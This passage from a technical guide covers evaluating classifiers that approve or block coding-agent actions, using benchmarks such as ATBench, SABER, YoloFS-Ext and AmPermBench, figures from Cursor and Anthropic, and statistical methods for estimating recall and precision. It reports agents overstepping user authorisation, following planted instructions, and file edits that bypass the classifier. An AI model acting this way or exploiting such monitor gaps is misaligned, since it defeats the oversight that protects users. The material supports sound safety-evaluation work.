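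Synthetic cases are the easiest to produce in bulk, and their writers decide how danger appears in them. For *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,139 sessions that each build up to a harmful step. They then replaced alarming words, such as "transfer" and "knife", with neutral ones and compared how monitoring models handled the two versions. In the original version, Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ-32B, an open model, both stopped more than 60% of the sessions too early. After the replacement, 115 of Gemini's early stops moved to the right part of the session, but only 27 of QwQ's did.

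Sun and colleagues conclude that the open models they tested depend more on vocabulary. These counts are weak evidence for that, because a model that still stops too early without the alarming words must be reacting to something else. Their individual cases are more convincing. Small models stopped harmless operations as soon as a payment came up, yet failed to recognise an overheating autoclave when the text mentioned only rising pressure and the sound of expanding metal. A synthetic test set full of words like "steal" and "destroy" would overstate such a model's recall. Rewriting the cases in neutral language and running them again would test for this and takes little work.

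### Cursor's evaluation set

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, combined real and synthetic cases to test the classifier behind its Auto-review mode, a separate product from OpenAI's mode of the same name. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that they started with roughly 12 hours of internal developer sessions. They cut these down and removed duplicates of common actions, which left 6,122 labelled rows. For a single developer, that would be one row every seven seconds, so the 12 hours probably cover many people working at once.

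If one action in 10,000 is risky, a set of that size would contain fewer than one risky action on average. Gomes and McPeak say the worst cases were too rare in normal use, so they generated cases in which the agent might read secrets, touch production data, follow untrusted instructions or cause large side effects. The real sessions mainly showed whether the classifier would interfere with routine work.

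Removing duplicates saves labelling time, but it changes what the false-positive rate measures. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmless actions are repeats of ten routine commands that the classifier always allows, and it wrongly blocks 5 of the other 100. Its false-positive rate is 0.5% on all 1,000 actions but 4.5% on the 110 that remain after deduplication. Users will experience the 0.5% rate, though the 4.5% rate is useful for finding mistakes. A team can report both if it records how often each row occurred in the original traffic.

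Cursor also had to relabel or rebuild the test set whenever it changed the categories of behaviour the classifier should recognise. Otherwise, it would have been testing the new classifier against the old policy. Results from before and after such a change aren't comparable unless the team also scores the old classifier on the new labels.

Cursor's classifier can open files in the workspace before it decides, so the tests ran through the same backend as the product. They therefore also covered failures outside the model's judgement, such as a reply that the software couldn't parse. Cursor also ran cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, Gomes and McPeak usually took this to mean that the policy or prompt was unclear. In a single run, such a case would count as a catch or a miss largely by chance.

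Cursor hasn't published a recall or precision figure from this set. It reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode include at least one interruption. These figures are useful for judging how often the classifier interrupts users, but they don't measure its accuracy, since a program that blocked actions at random could have the same 4% block rate.

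### What public benchmarks contain

Public benchmarks provide labelled risky cases. Most test whether a model can judge a whole session. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic sessions, including pairs built on the same scenario in which the agent causes harm in one version and avoids it in the other. People checked the entire set and changed five of the safe-or-unsafe labels. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compares detectors on ATBench and five other sets, including R-Judge, ASSEBench and AgentDojo. Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on SABER, where an ordinary development request can lead a coding agent into a specific harm, and on YoloFS-Ext, their own collection of dangerous tasks and safe counterparts. The last row below is AmPermBench, the benchmark by Ji and colleagues.

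| Set | One example is | Size | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | A session record | 564 | – |
| ASSEBench | A session record | 2,293 | – |
| ATBench | A synthetic session | 1,000 | 49.7% |
| PASTABench | A synthetic session | 1,139 | 100% |
| AgentDojo | A session the tester runs | Up to the tester | Depends on the agent |
| SABER, shell tasks | A task the tester runs | 682 | 19.7% or 52.7%, depending on the agent |
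| YoloFS-Ext | A task with a fixed command | 204 | 50% |
| AmPermBench | A state-changing action | 253 | 56.1% |

The sizes of R-Judge and ASSEBench come from a comparison by Li and colleagues, which doesn't give the share of unsafe examples in either. For AgentDojo and SABER, that share depends on the agent being tested. In AgentDojo, testers run an agent and plant instructions for it to find. Jiao and Anderson labelled a session unsafe if the agent carried out the planted task, so an agent that follows planted instructions more often produces more unsafe sessions. On SABER, with no approval system in place, one agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks and another in 52.7%.

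Test sets with a fixed share of risky examples are often about half risky. This is an efficient way to measure recall and the false-positive rate together, but it makes precision look much better than it would be in use. On ATBench, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 87.1% and a precision of 68.5%, which means it flagged about 199 of the 503 safe sessions, or 40%. Precision was this high only because so many of the sessions were unsafe.

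ATBench also has only one label per session, so it can't directly score a classifier that allows or blocks single actions. Each public set also defines "unsafe" differently. AgentDoG, a detector built for agent sessions, had a macro-F1 score of 92.7 on R-Judge but 44.7 on a set called TraceSafe. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results, with 100 as a perfect score.

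A classifier may also score well on a public set because it was trained on similar data. Jiao and Anderson built a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. When its training data included part of ATBench, one version scored 95.0 on the rest (95% confidence interval ±2.8). When they trained it only on the other five benchmarks, it scored 60.4 on ATBench. A team's result on a public set is more like the first score if the classifier's developers trained on that set or on data from the same generator. Jiao and Anderson note that ATBench comes from the same pipeline as AgentDoG's training data.

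Published labels also need spot checks. Wu and colleagues audited SABER's automatic judge and found that it had treated a text search for the word "scp" as a use of `scp`, a program that copies files to other machines. It had also counted checking a script's syntax as running the script. Correcting such errors lowered the measured rate of harm for every system they tested, by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points.

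### Harmless actions that look risky

Most harmless traffic is too easy to show whether a classifier can tell risky actions from ones that only look risky. It consists largely of test runs, searches and small edits, so even a classifier that blocked anything containing "delete" would have a low false-positive rate on it. Hard negatives are harmless actions chosen because they closely resemble risky ones. The safe twins in YoloFS-Ext are about as hard as negatives can be, because they differ from their risky counterparts only in the code inside the tool.

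Wu and colleagues built the twins from 13 small projects. In each, the user asks for something routine, such as a backup, and the agent runs a tool to do it. In the dangerous version, the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request never mentioned. The harmful code is in a plain script, in a script called by a Makefile, in a longer chain of scripts, or in a compiled program. They dropped cases where the damage fell on files the user had asked the agent to move, because the label would have been debatable. They then ran every tool to confirm that each dangerous version did damage and its harmless twin did none.

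Here is how often several systems blocked the decisive command:

| System | Harmful commands blocked (of 102) | Safe twins blocked (of 102) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code auto mode, with a substitute model | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model that applies a written policy, blocked 15 harmful commands and 16 of their harmless twins. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which Fiedler calls J, is −0.01, so its decisions on these pairs had essentially nothing to do with whether the command was harmful. It probably blocked commands because they used an unfamiliar tool. Easier negatives would have hidden this failure. The model blocked only 3.6% of all the commands it judged in these tasks, and a tester who compared that with the 14.7% of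 harmful commands it blocked might conclude that it was four times as likely to block a harmful command as an ordinary one.

This reaction is clearer in the approving model that Wu and colleagues gave only the command. It blocked every harmless twin that ran as `./run.sh` or `./tool`. When the same operations ran through `make go`, it blocked 11.5% in one arrangement and none in the other.

Twins test whether the classifier has the information it needs. None of the systems in the table routinely received the code inside the tool, so their poor results here don't mean they would fail on a force-push or a leaked password, where the danger is visible in the command itself. The twins also cover only one kind of harm, damage to a single file. Auto mode ran with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as its classifier model, so its row doesn't measure the product that Anthropic ships.

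Jiao and Anderson found the same pattern with different pairs. They used pairs of TraceSafe sessions that had the same messages and final action and differed only in that one version left out part of the called tool's description. Three guard models ranked the unsafe version as riskier no more often than chance.

Teams can also make pairs of test cases that differ only in what the user authorised. For example, both cases can contain the same command to delete a set of remote branches, but the user names those branches in one and only asks for a cleanup in the other. Teams can also use harmless actions that the classifier wrongly blocked as hard negatives, but these need a separate score. If a team mixes them into a sample of ordinary traffic, the measured false-positive rate will rise with the number added.

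### AmPermBench

AmPermBench tests authorisation with risky and harmless targets that are easy to confuse. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts covering four jobs: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services, and deleting stored files (artifacts). Each job has 32 prompts that vary in how explicit the wording is (four levels), how many targets it could match (four levels), and how much impact a mistake would have (low or high). The wording ranges from an instruction to "cancel the stale job", with the job's exact name, to a remark that a stale job "could use attention".

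An answer key lists the permitted targets for each prompt, using the ticket number, owner and environment that the user gave. For one ticket, for example, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but must leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts once each, in auto mode, inside isolated containers with simulated command-line tools. One session timed out. The others produced 253 actions that changed something, and Claude Opus compared each with the answer key:

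| Job | Risky, blocked | Risky, allowed | Miss rate | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 53.1% | 6 | 51 | 10.5% |
| Delete artifacts | 6 | 78 | 92.9% | 1 | 3 | 25.0% |
| Delete branches | 5 | 17 | 77.3% | 2 | 8 | 20.0% |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 75.0% | 13 | 27 | 32.5% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 22 | 89 | 19.8% |

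The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues computed it by resampling whole prompts, since actions from the same prompt tend to be similar. They give the false-positive rate for restarting services as 29.5%, but that figure divides the 13 wrong blocks by all 44 actions, including the risky ones. The number of wrong blocks also depends partly on how the test was run, because the agent often retried the commands one at a time after a block, and each retry added a row.

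A person relabelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44. Ji and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82, which seems to treat the four outcomes (risky or harmless, blocked or allowed) as separate labels. Nobody disputed whether an action had been blocked, so including that distinction inflates kappa. For the risky-or-harmless label alone, kappa would be about 0.76. Ji and colleagues also report that reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But six disputes in 50 suggest about 30 in the full 253, so reversing only six understates how uncertain the labels are.

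Vague wording doesn't seem to be the main reason for the misses. The miss rate was 80.8% at the most explicit level and 87.8% at the vaguest, with no steady trend in between. The classifier missed 94.4% of risky actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when the prompt covered the widest range of targets. Ji and colleagues suggest that a batch command looks suspicious, while a precise command aimed at the wrong target looks routine. That's plausible, but the mix of jobs also changed between those levels, and the two confidence intervals overlap (83.3% to 100%, and 65.6% to 88.9%), although they write that the intervals don't. In the high-impact environments, the miss rate was lower (74.7% versus 88.1%) and the false-positive rate much higher (34.8% versus 9.2%), so the classifier flagged actions more readily there but wasn't clearly better at telling risky actions from harmless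 ones.

Auto mode changed the final outcomes only slightly. The agent safely completed 42 tasks (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) with all permission checks switched off.

### Actions that never reach the classifier

Of the 142 risky actions in AmPermBench, 51 were project file edits that bypassed the classifier. The other 91 reached it, and it allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%. The user is exposed to both kinds of miss, so the end-to-end miss rate is (51 + 64) / 142, or 81.0%. In terms of recall:

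end-to-end recall = coverage × classifier recall

Coverage is the share of risky actions that reach the classifier. Here it is 91/142, or 64.1%, and the classifier's recall on those 91 actions is 27/91, or 29.7%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all risky actions that are flagged, 19.0%, so the miss rate is 81.0%. Coverage has to be calculated over the risky actions only. The figure for all 253 actions is similar here, at 63.2%, but the two could differ widely in ordinary coding, where most edits are harmless.

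The formula also shows how much each fix would help. A perfect classifier with the same coverage would still miss 35.9% of the risky actions. Sending every edit to the existing classifier would raise end-to-end recall from 19.0% to only 29.7%, assuming it judges edits as well as it judges commands.

Some of the missing coverage may be specific to the simulation. Of the 51 edits, 49 occurred in the artifact task, where the agent edited a file that stood in for a storage service. With a real storage service, editing a local file wouldn't normally delete anything. Ji and colleagues reply that some teams keep live configuration and infrastructure definitions in project files, and that these teams would have the same gap in coverage. A team can estimate its own coverage by listing the risky actions it knows of and checking which ones its classifier would have received.

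Anthropic doesn't say whether its 52 cases included any edits of this kind. If all 52 reached the classifier, 17% is the miss rate of the classifier alone, and the end-to-end miss rate also depends on what share of risky actions reach the classifier in real use. If 90% do, for example, end-to-end recall would drop from 83% to about 74%.

Coverage explains only part of the gap between the 17% and 81.0% miss rates, because the two sets also contain different actions. Anthropic's come from ordinary work and were included because someone noticed them. AmPermBench's come from prompts designed to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and its answer key marks every overstep, including minor ones that no employee would have reported. Both miss rates can therefore be correct. Neither source gives the real mix of actions, but if a fifth of a company's risky actions resembled those in AmPermBench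 and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, its miss rate would be about 30%.

The confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4% only describes how much the miss rate might vary with another set of prompts of the same kinds, in the same proportions. Without the artifact prompts, the miss rate is 37 out of 58, or 63.8%, which is well below the interval even though the agent, the classifier and the answer key haven't changed. An interval calculated from one workload doesn't account for a change of workload, however many examples it is based on. Reports should therefore state the workload and denominator with any recall figure. For AmPermBench, the classifier caught 27 of 142 unauthorised changes, including file edits, on operations tasks with easily confused targets. For Anthropic, it caught 43 of 52 overeager actions that someone had noticed in real sessions.

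## Estimating precision and recall when risky actions are rare

The way a team samples its actions determines which rates it can calculate from them. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions give recall and its 10,000 real calls give a false-positive rate, but the two sets don't give precision, because neither shows how often risky actions occur in real traffic. Other ways of sampling do give precision, though they make recall harder to estimate:

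| What the team labels | What it can estimate directly | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all actions | Every rate | Enough risky actions for a useful recall figure |
| Separate sets of risky and harmless actions | Recall and false-positive rate | Prevalence, and therefore precision |
| Separate samples of blocked and allowed actions | Precision, and the risky share of allowed actions | Recall, until the team weights the samples |

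### A random sample of all actions

The team can estimate precision and recall from a random sample without adjustment by labeling every action in it and counting the true and false positives and negatives. Suppose one action in 1,000 is risky and the classifier performs as Anthropic reported, with a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. A sample of 10,000 actions would contain about 10 risky ones. The classifier would block about 8 of those, along with about 40 safe actions. The team would then be estimating the false-positive rate from 9,990 actions and precision from 48, but recall from only 10.

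Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how quickly this gets worse as prevalence falls. If *w* is the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) that the team can accept in its recall figure, then

labels needed = recall × (1 − recall) / (*w*² × prevalence)

To estimate a recall of 83% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, a team needs about 217 risky actions. That takes 21,700 labels if one action in 100 is risky, 217,000 if one in 1,000 is, and 2.2 million if one in 10,000 is. The sample-size formula for accuracy doesn't include prevalence, so a sample large enough to measure accuracy well can still be far too small to measure recall.

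Random sampling can give too imprecise an estimate of recall even when the class of interest isn't especially rare. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) gives an illustrative example from Yahoo Mail, where classifiers sort emails into categories such as travel and invoices. Out of 5,000 random emails, 246 (about 5%) belonged to the category being measured, and the classifier had found 138 of them. Estimated recall was therefore 56.1%, plus or minus 6.2 points, while the team's target was a margin of 5 points. If only 1 in 1,000 emails had belonged to the category, labeling 5,000 would have found about five examples.

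### Separate sets and the precision formula

Collecting risky and harmless actions separately avoids this problem, because the team can gather as many of each as it can find. But the resulting mix doesn't match real traffic, so the team needs a separate estimate of the prevalence of risky actions to calculate precision.

The formula follows from counting blocks. In a stream of *N* actions, *N* × prevalence are risky, and the classifier blocks a share of those equal to its recall. The remaining *N* × (1 − prevalence) are harmless, and it blocks a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is the number of correct blocks divided by the number of all blocks, and *N* cancels out:

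precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Here is what it gives for a classifier with Anthropic's reported rates, in a stream of one million actions:

| Prevalence | Risky actions | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

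The classifier is equally good in all three rows. The number of wrong blocks hardly changes, because nearly all actions are harmless in every case. The number of correct blocks falls in proportion to prevalence. At these rates, precision drops below 50% when fewer than about one in 210 actions is risky.

Whether a precision of 2% is a problem depends on who handles the blocks. Anthropic points out that after a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry only once. A security team that investigates every block would read about 49 wrong ones for each risky action it found.

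The number of denials also doesn't show whether a classifier is useful, because many of them may be wrong. In its August 2026 article, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto's figure could therefore occur even if the agent never attempted anything risky. Someone would have to read the denials to find out whether they were correct.

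Prevalence is usually the least certain input, and few teams know theirs to within a factor of two. If one action in 1,000 is risky, a classifier with 83% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate has a precision of 17%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.3% raises precision to 22%, while raising recall to 90% instead adds only about one point. Doubling the prevalence raises precision to 29%, and halving it lowers precision to 9%.

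Small errors in the false-positive rate can also change precision a lot. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier with a recall of 60%, give or take 6 points, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, give or take 0.05 points. The second margin is half the false-positive rate. At a prevalence of about 1 in 690, precision could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. Brabec and colleagues therefore recommend judging errors relative to the rate, and collecting more harmless examples when the false-positive rate is very low.

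A team with a recall figure it trusts can estimate the prevalence of risky actions by multiplying the share of actions the classifier blocks by the share of those blocks that are correct, then dividing by recall. If the classifier blocks 0.5% of actions, one block in five is correct, and recall is 83%, the estimated prevalence is about 0.12%. The estimate is only as accurate as the recall figure, which may come from risky actions that were unusually easy to notice.

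Estimates based on preselected sessions don't show how common a behavior is overall. Anthropic's figure of 2.4% for serious unrequested harm in auto mode, for example, covers only sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged, and the rate across all sessions is probably much lower.

### Precision on a half-risky benchmark

Risky cases are hundreds or thousands of times more common in benchmarks with equal numbers of risky and harmless cases than in ordinary traffic. If GPT-5.4 kept its ATBench error rates, its precision would drop from 68.5% to 0.2% in a stream where one session in 1,000 was unsafe.

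If about half the actions in a test set are risky, a program that can't tell risky actions from harmless ones can still get a precision of about 50%. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about whether an agent should go ahead, labels 56 of its 106 scenarios "proceed". A program that stopped the agent every time would be right in the other 50, for a precision of 47%. In AmPermBench, auto mode blocked 27 risky actions and 22 harmless ones, so its precision was 55%. But blocking actions at random would have had about the same precision, because 56% of all the actions in the test were risky.

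Hard negatives raise a benchmark's false-positive rate, so calculating precision from that rate and a realistic prevalence will give too low an estimate. An estimate of precision in use should take its false-positive rate from ordinary traffic.

Prevalence can even change which of two systems looks better. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low). Anthropic published rates for the first stage of its classifier alone and for both stages together, so it's possible to compare the two:

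| | F1 if half of actions are risky | F1 if 1 in 1,000 is risky |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 92.5% | 2.2% |
| Both stages | 90.5% | 28.5% |

On a balanced set, the first stage alone scores best because it misses fewer risky actions and its 8.5% false-positive rate lowers precision only slightly. In realistic traffic, where risky actions are rare, false positives far outnumber correct flags, and the first stage alone no longer scores best. Brabec and colleagues found a similar reversal and suggest plotting precision or F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value.

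Discarding examples until the test set has a realistic mix fixes the mismatch but wastes labels. To get a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 alongside 10,000 harmless calls, Anthropic would have had to discard 42 of its 52 risky actions. Brabec and colleagues tried this approach with an image classifier that looked for one kind of lizard, which appeared in 1 in 1,000 images. To estimate precision at a prevalence of 1 in 100, they randomly cut the set down to about 5,000 images, and repeated this 30 times. The resulting precision-recall curves varied widely, even though the classifier was the same each time. Using the whole set and adjusting precision with the formula avoided this noise.

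### Counting every block as a mistake

Some teams skip labelling harmless actions altogether. They run the classifier on ordinary traffic and count every block as a false positive, on the grounds that almost everything in the traffic is harmless. What they measure this way is the block rate:

block rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

The block rate is a weighted average of recall and the false-positive rate, so it lies between them. If the classifier blocks risky actions at least as often as harmless ones, the block rate can't be lower than the false-positive rate, so it can be used as an upper bound on that rate. Most classifiers meet this condition easily, but auto mode narrowly failed it on AmPermBench. It blocked 19.0% of risky actions and 19.8% of harmless ones, so its block rate of 19.4% was below its false-positive rate.

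The block rate is a closer bound on the false-positive rate when risky actions are rarer. With a recall of 83% and a true false-positive rate of 0.4%, the block rate would be 0.41% if one action in 10,000 is risky and 0.48% if one in 1,000 is. If one in 100 is risky, it would be 1.23%, about three times the true false-positive rate.

The bound also applies only to the traffic that the team counted. If 2,000 of 10,000 tool calls reach the classifier and it blocks 40, the bound is 0.4% for all calls and 2% for the calls it classified. The bound has a margin of error too, because the calls are a sample and another 10,000 might contain 30 blocks or 50.

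If Anthropic's 0.4% is really a block rate, it also limits how common risky actions could have been. About 40 of the 10,000 calls were blocked, so at most about 40 were both risky and blocked. With a recall of 83%, at most about 48 calls were risky, or roughly one in 200. The precision of the blocks could still be anything from 0% to 100%. But reading 40 blocked calls at 30 seconds each takes only 20 minutes, so a team in this position has little reason to rely on the bound.

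### Sampling blocked and allowed actions separately

Once the classifier has run on a stream of actions, the team knows exactly how many were flagged and how many were not. It can then label a random sample from each group and scale the results up to the full group.

Suppose a classifier judges one million actions and blocks 5,000. The team labels 500 of the blocked actions and finds that 100 are risky. It also labels 5,000 of the 995,000 allowed actions and finds that 1 is risky:

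| | Actions in the stream | Labelled | Risky in the sample | Each label stands for | Estimated risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 actions | 1,000 |
| Allowed | 995,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 199 actions | 199 |

Precision is 100 out of 500, or 20%. Recall is 1,000 / (1,000 + 199), or about 83%. The prevalence is 1,199 in a million, and the false-positive rate is about 4,000 out of 998,801, or 0.4%. A team that forgot the weighting would divide 100 by 101 and report a recall of 99%.

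Although the recall estimate uses 5,500 labels, it depends almost entirely on one missed action. The 95% confidence interval for one risky action in 5,000 labels runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900, so the allowed group could contain between 5 and 1,109 risky actions. With 1,000 risky actions in the blocked group, recall could be anywhere from 47% to over 99%. The 500 labelled blocks add little to this uncertainty, because their precision interval of about 17% to 24% would by itself move recall only between 81% and 86%.

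If the allowed group really does contain 199 risky actions, a random sample of 5,000 will find one on average, but it can easily find none or several:

| Misses found | Chance of finding that many | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 83% |
| 2 | 18% | 72% |
| 3 | 6% | 63% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 56% or less |

More than a third of the time, the team would find no misses and estimate perfect recall. Webber (2012) studied this problem for legal document searches in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. Lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search missed. He points out that people who test their own system have a perverse incentive to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss.

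The recall estimate is also too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so its recall is 25%. A tester who labels 100 retrieved documents and 100 others will estimate 31% on average. About one sample in twenty will contain none of the missed documents, so the estimate will be 100%. In the million-action example, the average estimate is about two points too high.

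To estimate end-to-end recall, the team can add the actions that bypass the classifier as a third group with its own sample and weight.

### Why labelling only the blocks isn't enough

Blocked actions are convenient to label because there are so few of them. If the team labelled all 5,000, it would know precision with no sampling error. It would still know almost nothing about recall, because those labels don't show how many of the 995,000 allowed actions were risky. Recall would be 100% if none of them were and 0.1% if all of them were.

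Tracking precision alone can also make a worse classifier look better. Suppose the team changes its classifier to block only the most blatant cases, and it now blocks 500 actions, 450 of them risky. Precision rises from 20% to 90%, but if the stream still contains about 1,199 risky actions, recall falls from 83% to 38%.

### Dividing the labelling budget

Given a fixed number of labels, a team has to decide how many to spend on blocked actions and how many on allowed ones. More labels on the blocked actions always make precision more certain. For recall, there is a best split, which Shang and colleagues derive. Writing the odds of a rate *p* as *p* / (1 − *p*), it is

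blocked labels / allowed labels = √(odds that an allowed action is risky / odds that a blocked action is risky)

In the million-action example, the odds are about 0.0002 for allowed actions and 0.25 for blocked ones. The ratio is 0.028, so out of 5,500 labels, about 151 should go to blocked actions and 5,349 to allowed ones. This table compares that split with some others:

| Blocked labels | Allowed labels | Margin of error for precision | Extra uncertainty in recall, compared with the best split |
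|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (as in a random sample) | 5,472 | ±14.8 points | 5% |
| 151 (best for recall) | 5,349 | ±6.4 points | none |
| 500 | 5,000 | ±3.5 points | 2% |
| 1,100 | 4,400 | ±2.4 points | 9% |
| 2,750 | 2,750 | ±1.5 points | 38% |

The last column uses a standard approximation that is poor when a sample contains only one miss, so it can guide the choice of split but shouldn't be used to calculate an interval. It shows that the exact split matters little within a wide range. Labelling 500 blocks instead of 151 makes the precision estimate almost twice as certain and the recall estimate barely less certain. Shang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and generally recommend labelling extra flagged items. Webber found that putting 20% of the labels on retrieved documents came close to the best result for recall in most of his scenarios, but warned that this left too few for a good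 estimate of precision. With 5,500 labels and a classifier that blocks as rarely as this one, 20% is 1,100 blocks, which is plenty for estimating precision.

To use the formula, the team needs rough values for the rates it is trying to measure. Shang and colleagues take theirs from tests run before a classifier is deployed, and a small pilot sample would also work. A bad guess makes the split less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because the weights depend only on how many actions are in each group and how many of them the team labelled.

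For Yahoo Mail, sampling flagged and unflagged emails separately greatly reduced the number of labels needed. For the classifier in the 5,000-email example, getting the margins of error for both precision and recall within 5 points would require labeling 265 flagged emails and 4,340 unflagged ones. Random sampling would require about 7,700 labels to get the margin for recall alone within 5 points.

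Sampling blocked and allowed actions separately would help less with a coding agent's classifier. In the million-action example, estimating recall to within 5 points takes roughly 156,000 labels with the best split and 177,000 with a plain random sample. Most of the work in either case is finding enough misses among the allowed actions, where only one in 5,000 is risky, and separating the blocked actions doesn't make those misses more common. Reducing the labeling further requires knowing which allowed actions are more likely to be risky.

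### Using scores to choose which allowed actions to label

Some allowed actions are much more likely to be misses than others. Auto mode's two stages roughly sort them into a small group that the first stage flagged and the second cleared (about 8% of ordinary traffic) and a large group that the first stage never flagged. On Anthropic's real overeager actions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, so about three fifths of the misses came from the small group.

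If the million-action example followed the same pattern, the 199 misses would divide like this:

| Allowed actions | Number | Estimated misses | Rate | Labels (of 5,000) | Each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then cleared | 80,000 | 122 | 1 in 660 | 1,350 | 59 actions |
| Never flagged | 915,000 | 77 | 1 in 11,900 | 3,650 | 251 actions |

The split of labels follows a standard sampling rule that gives each group a share in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of the labels within it. The cleared actions make up 8% of the allowed traffic but get 27% of the labels. The team would expect to find between two and three misses instead of one, and its 5,000 labels would be as informative as about 7,500 chosen at random. Recall would still be very uncertain, mostly because of the 915,000 actions that neither stage flagged.

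If the classifier produces a numeric score for each action, the team can give each action its own chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein do this with importance sampling, which weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance. An action that was ten times as likely to be picked counts one tenth as much. For recall, their formula makes an allowed action's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its estimated probability of being risky. The team would therefore be ten times as likely to pick an action with a 1% probability as one with a 0.01% probability. If every action in a group has the same score, the method divides the labels between blocked and allowed actions in almost the same way as the formula from Shang and colleagues.

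Using scores from the classifier under test can bias the recall estimate, because the classifier may be confidently wrong about the risky actions it misses. If the team never labels actions with a score of zero, it will never find the misses among them, and its recall estimate will be too high however many labels it collects. Marchant and Rubinstein prevent this by giving every item that could affect the result a minimum chance of selection.

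That minimum shouldn't be tiny. Suppose a risky action had such a low score that its label stands for 10,000 actions. The estimate would leave it out unless it was picked, in which case the estimated number of misses would jump by 10,000 and recall in the example would fall to about 9%. Choosing some actions completely at random limits the size of such jumps. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest this for teams that want to reuse their labels for other measures. If half the selections are random, no action can have more than twice the weight it would have in a simple random sample.

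Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates each item's chance of being selected for labeling as labels come in, so it can recover from misleading scores. They tested it on seven datasets, including credit card fraud and pairs of product listings that might describe the same item. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared the estimated F1 scores with the true ones. On a dataset with about 1,075 non-matching pairs for every match, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that used scores. After 2,000 labels, their method was the best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets. Updating the chances made little difference when the scores were already accurate. On a dataset of tweets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, random sampling did about as well.

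These gains may not carry over fully to agent actions. Scores for matching product listings tend to be informative, but a risk classifier that answers only "block" or "allow" may not produce a useful score at all. Anthropic's findings give some reason for optimism, because in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. If a model scored danger separately from consent, it would probably give such actions a higher danger score than an ordinary test run.

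A second model can also supply the scores, preferably one that makes different mistakes from the classifier. Its errors do much less harm in scores than in labels, because people still label every selected action. If the model wrongly scores 1% of harmless actions as dangerous, people will waste part of the labelling budget on some of them, but the weights keep those mistakes from distorting the recall estimate.

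## Confidence intervals for a small number of risky actions

Anthropic scored auto mode on more than 11,000 actions in March 2026, but measured its miss rate on real overeager actions using only 52 examples. Testing more harmless actions would have made the false-positive rate more certain, but not the miss rate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, states the general rule that the sample size for recall is the number of risky examples, and the sample size for precision is the number of examples the classifier flagged.

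Take the invented team that labelled 1,000 logged actions and found 10 risky ones:

| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Precision | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| False-positive rate | 12 of 990 | 1.2% | 0.7% to 2.1% |

If the team labelled another 9,000 harmless actions, the interval for recall would still run from 49% to 94%.

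A method for computing 95% confidence intervals is meant to produce intervals that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The share that actually contain it is called the method's coverage. With small counts, coverage can be far below 95%, so the choice of method matters much more for 52 risky actions than for 10,000 harmless ones.

### The binomial model

The usual methods all start from the same model. Suppose the classifier's true miss rate is *p*, and the team tests it on *n* risky actions. If each action has the same chance *p* of being a miss, regardless of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

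chance of exactly *x* misses = C(*n*, *x*) × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

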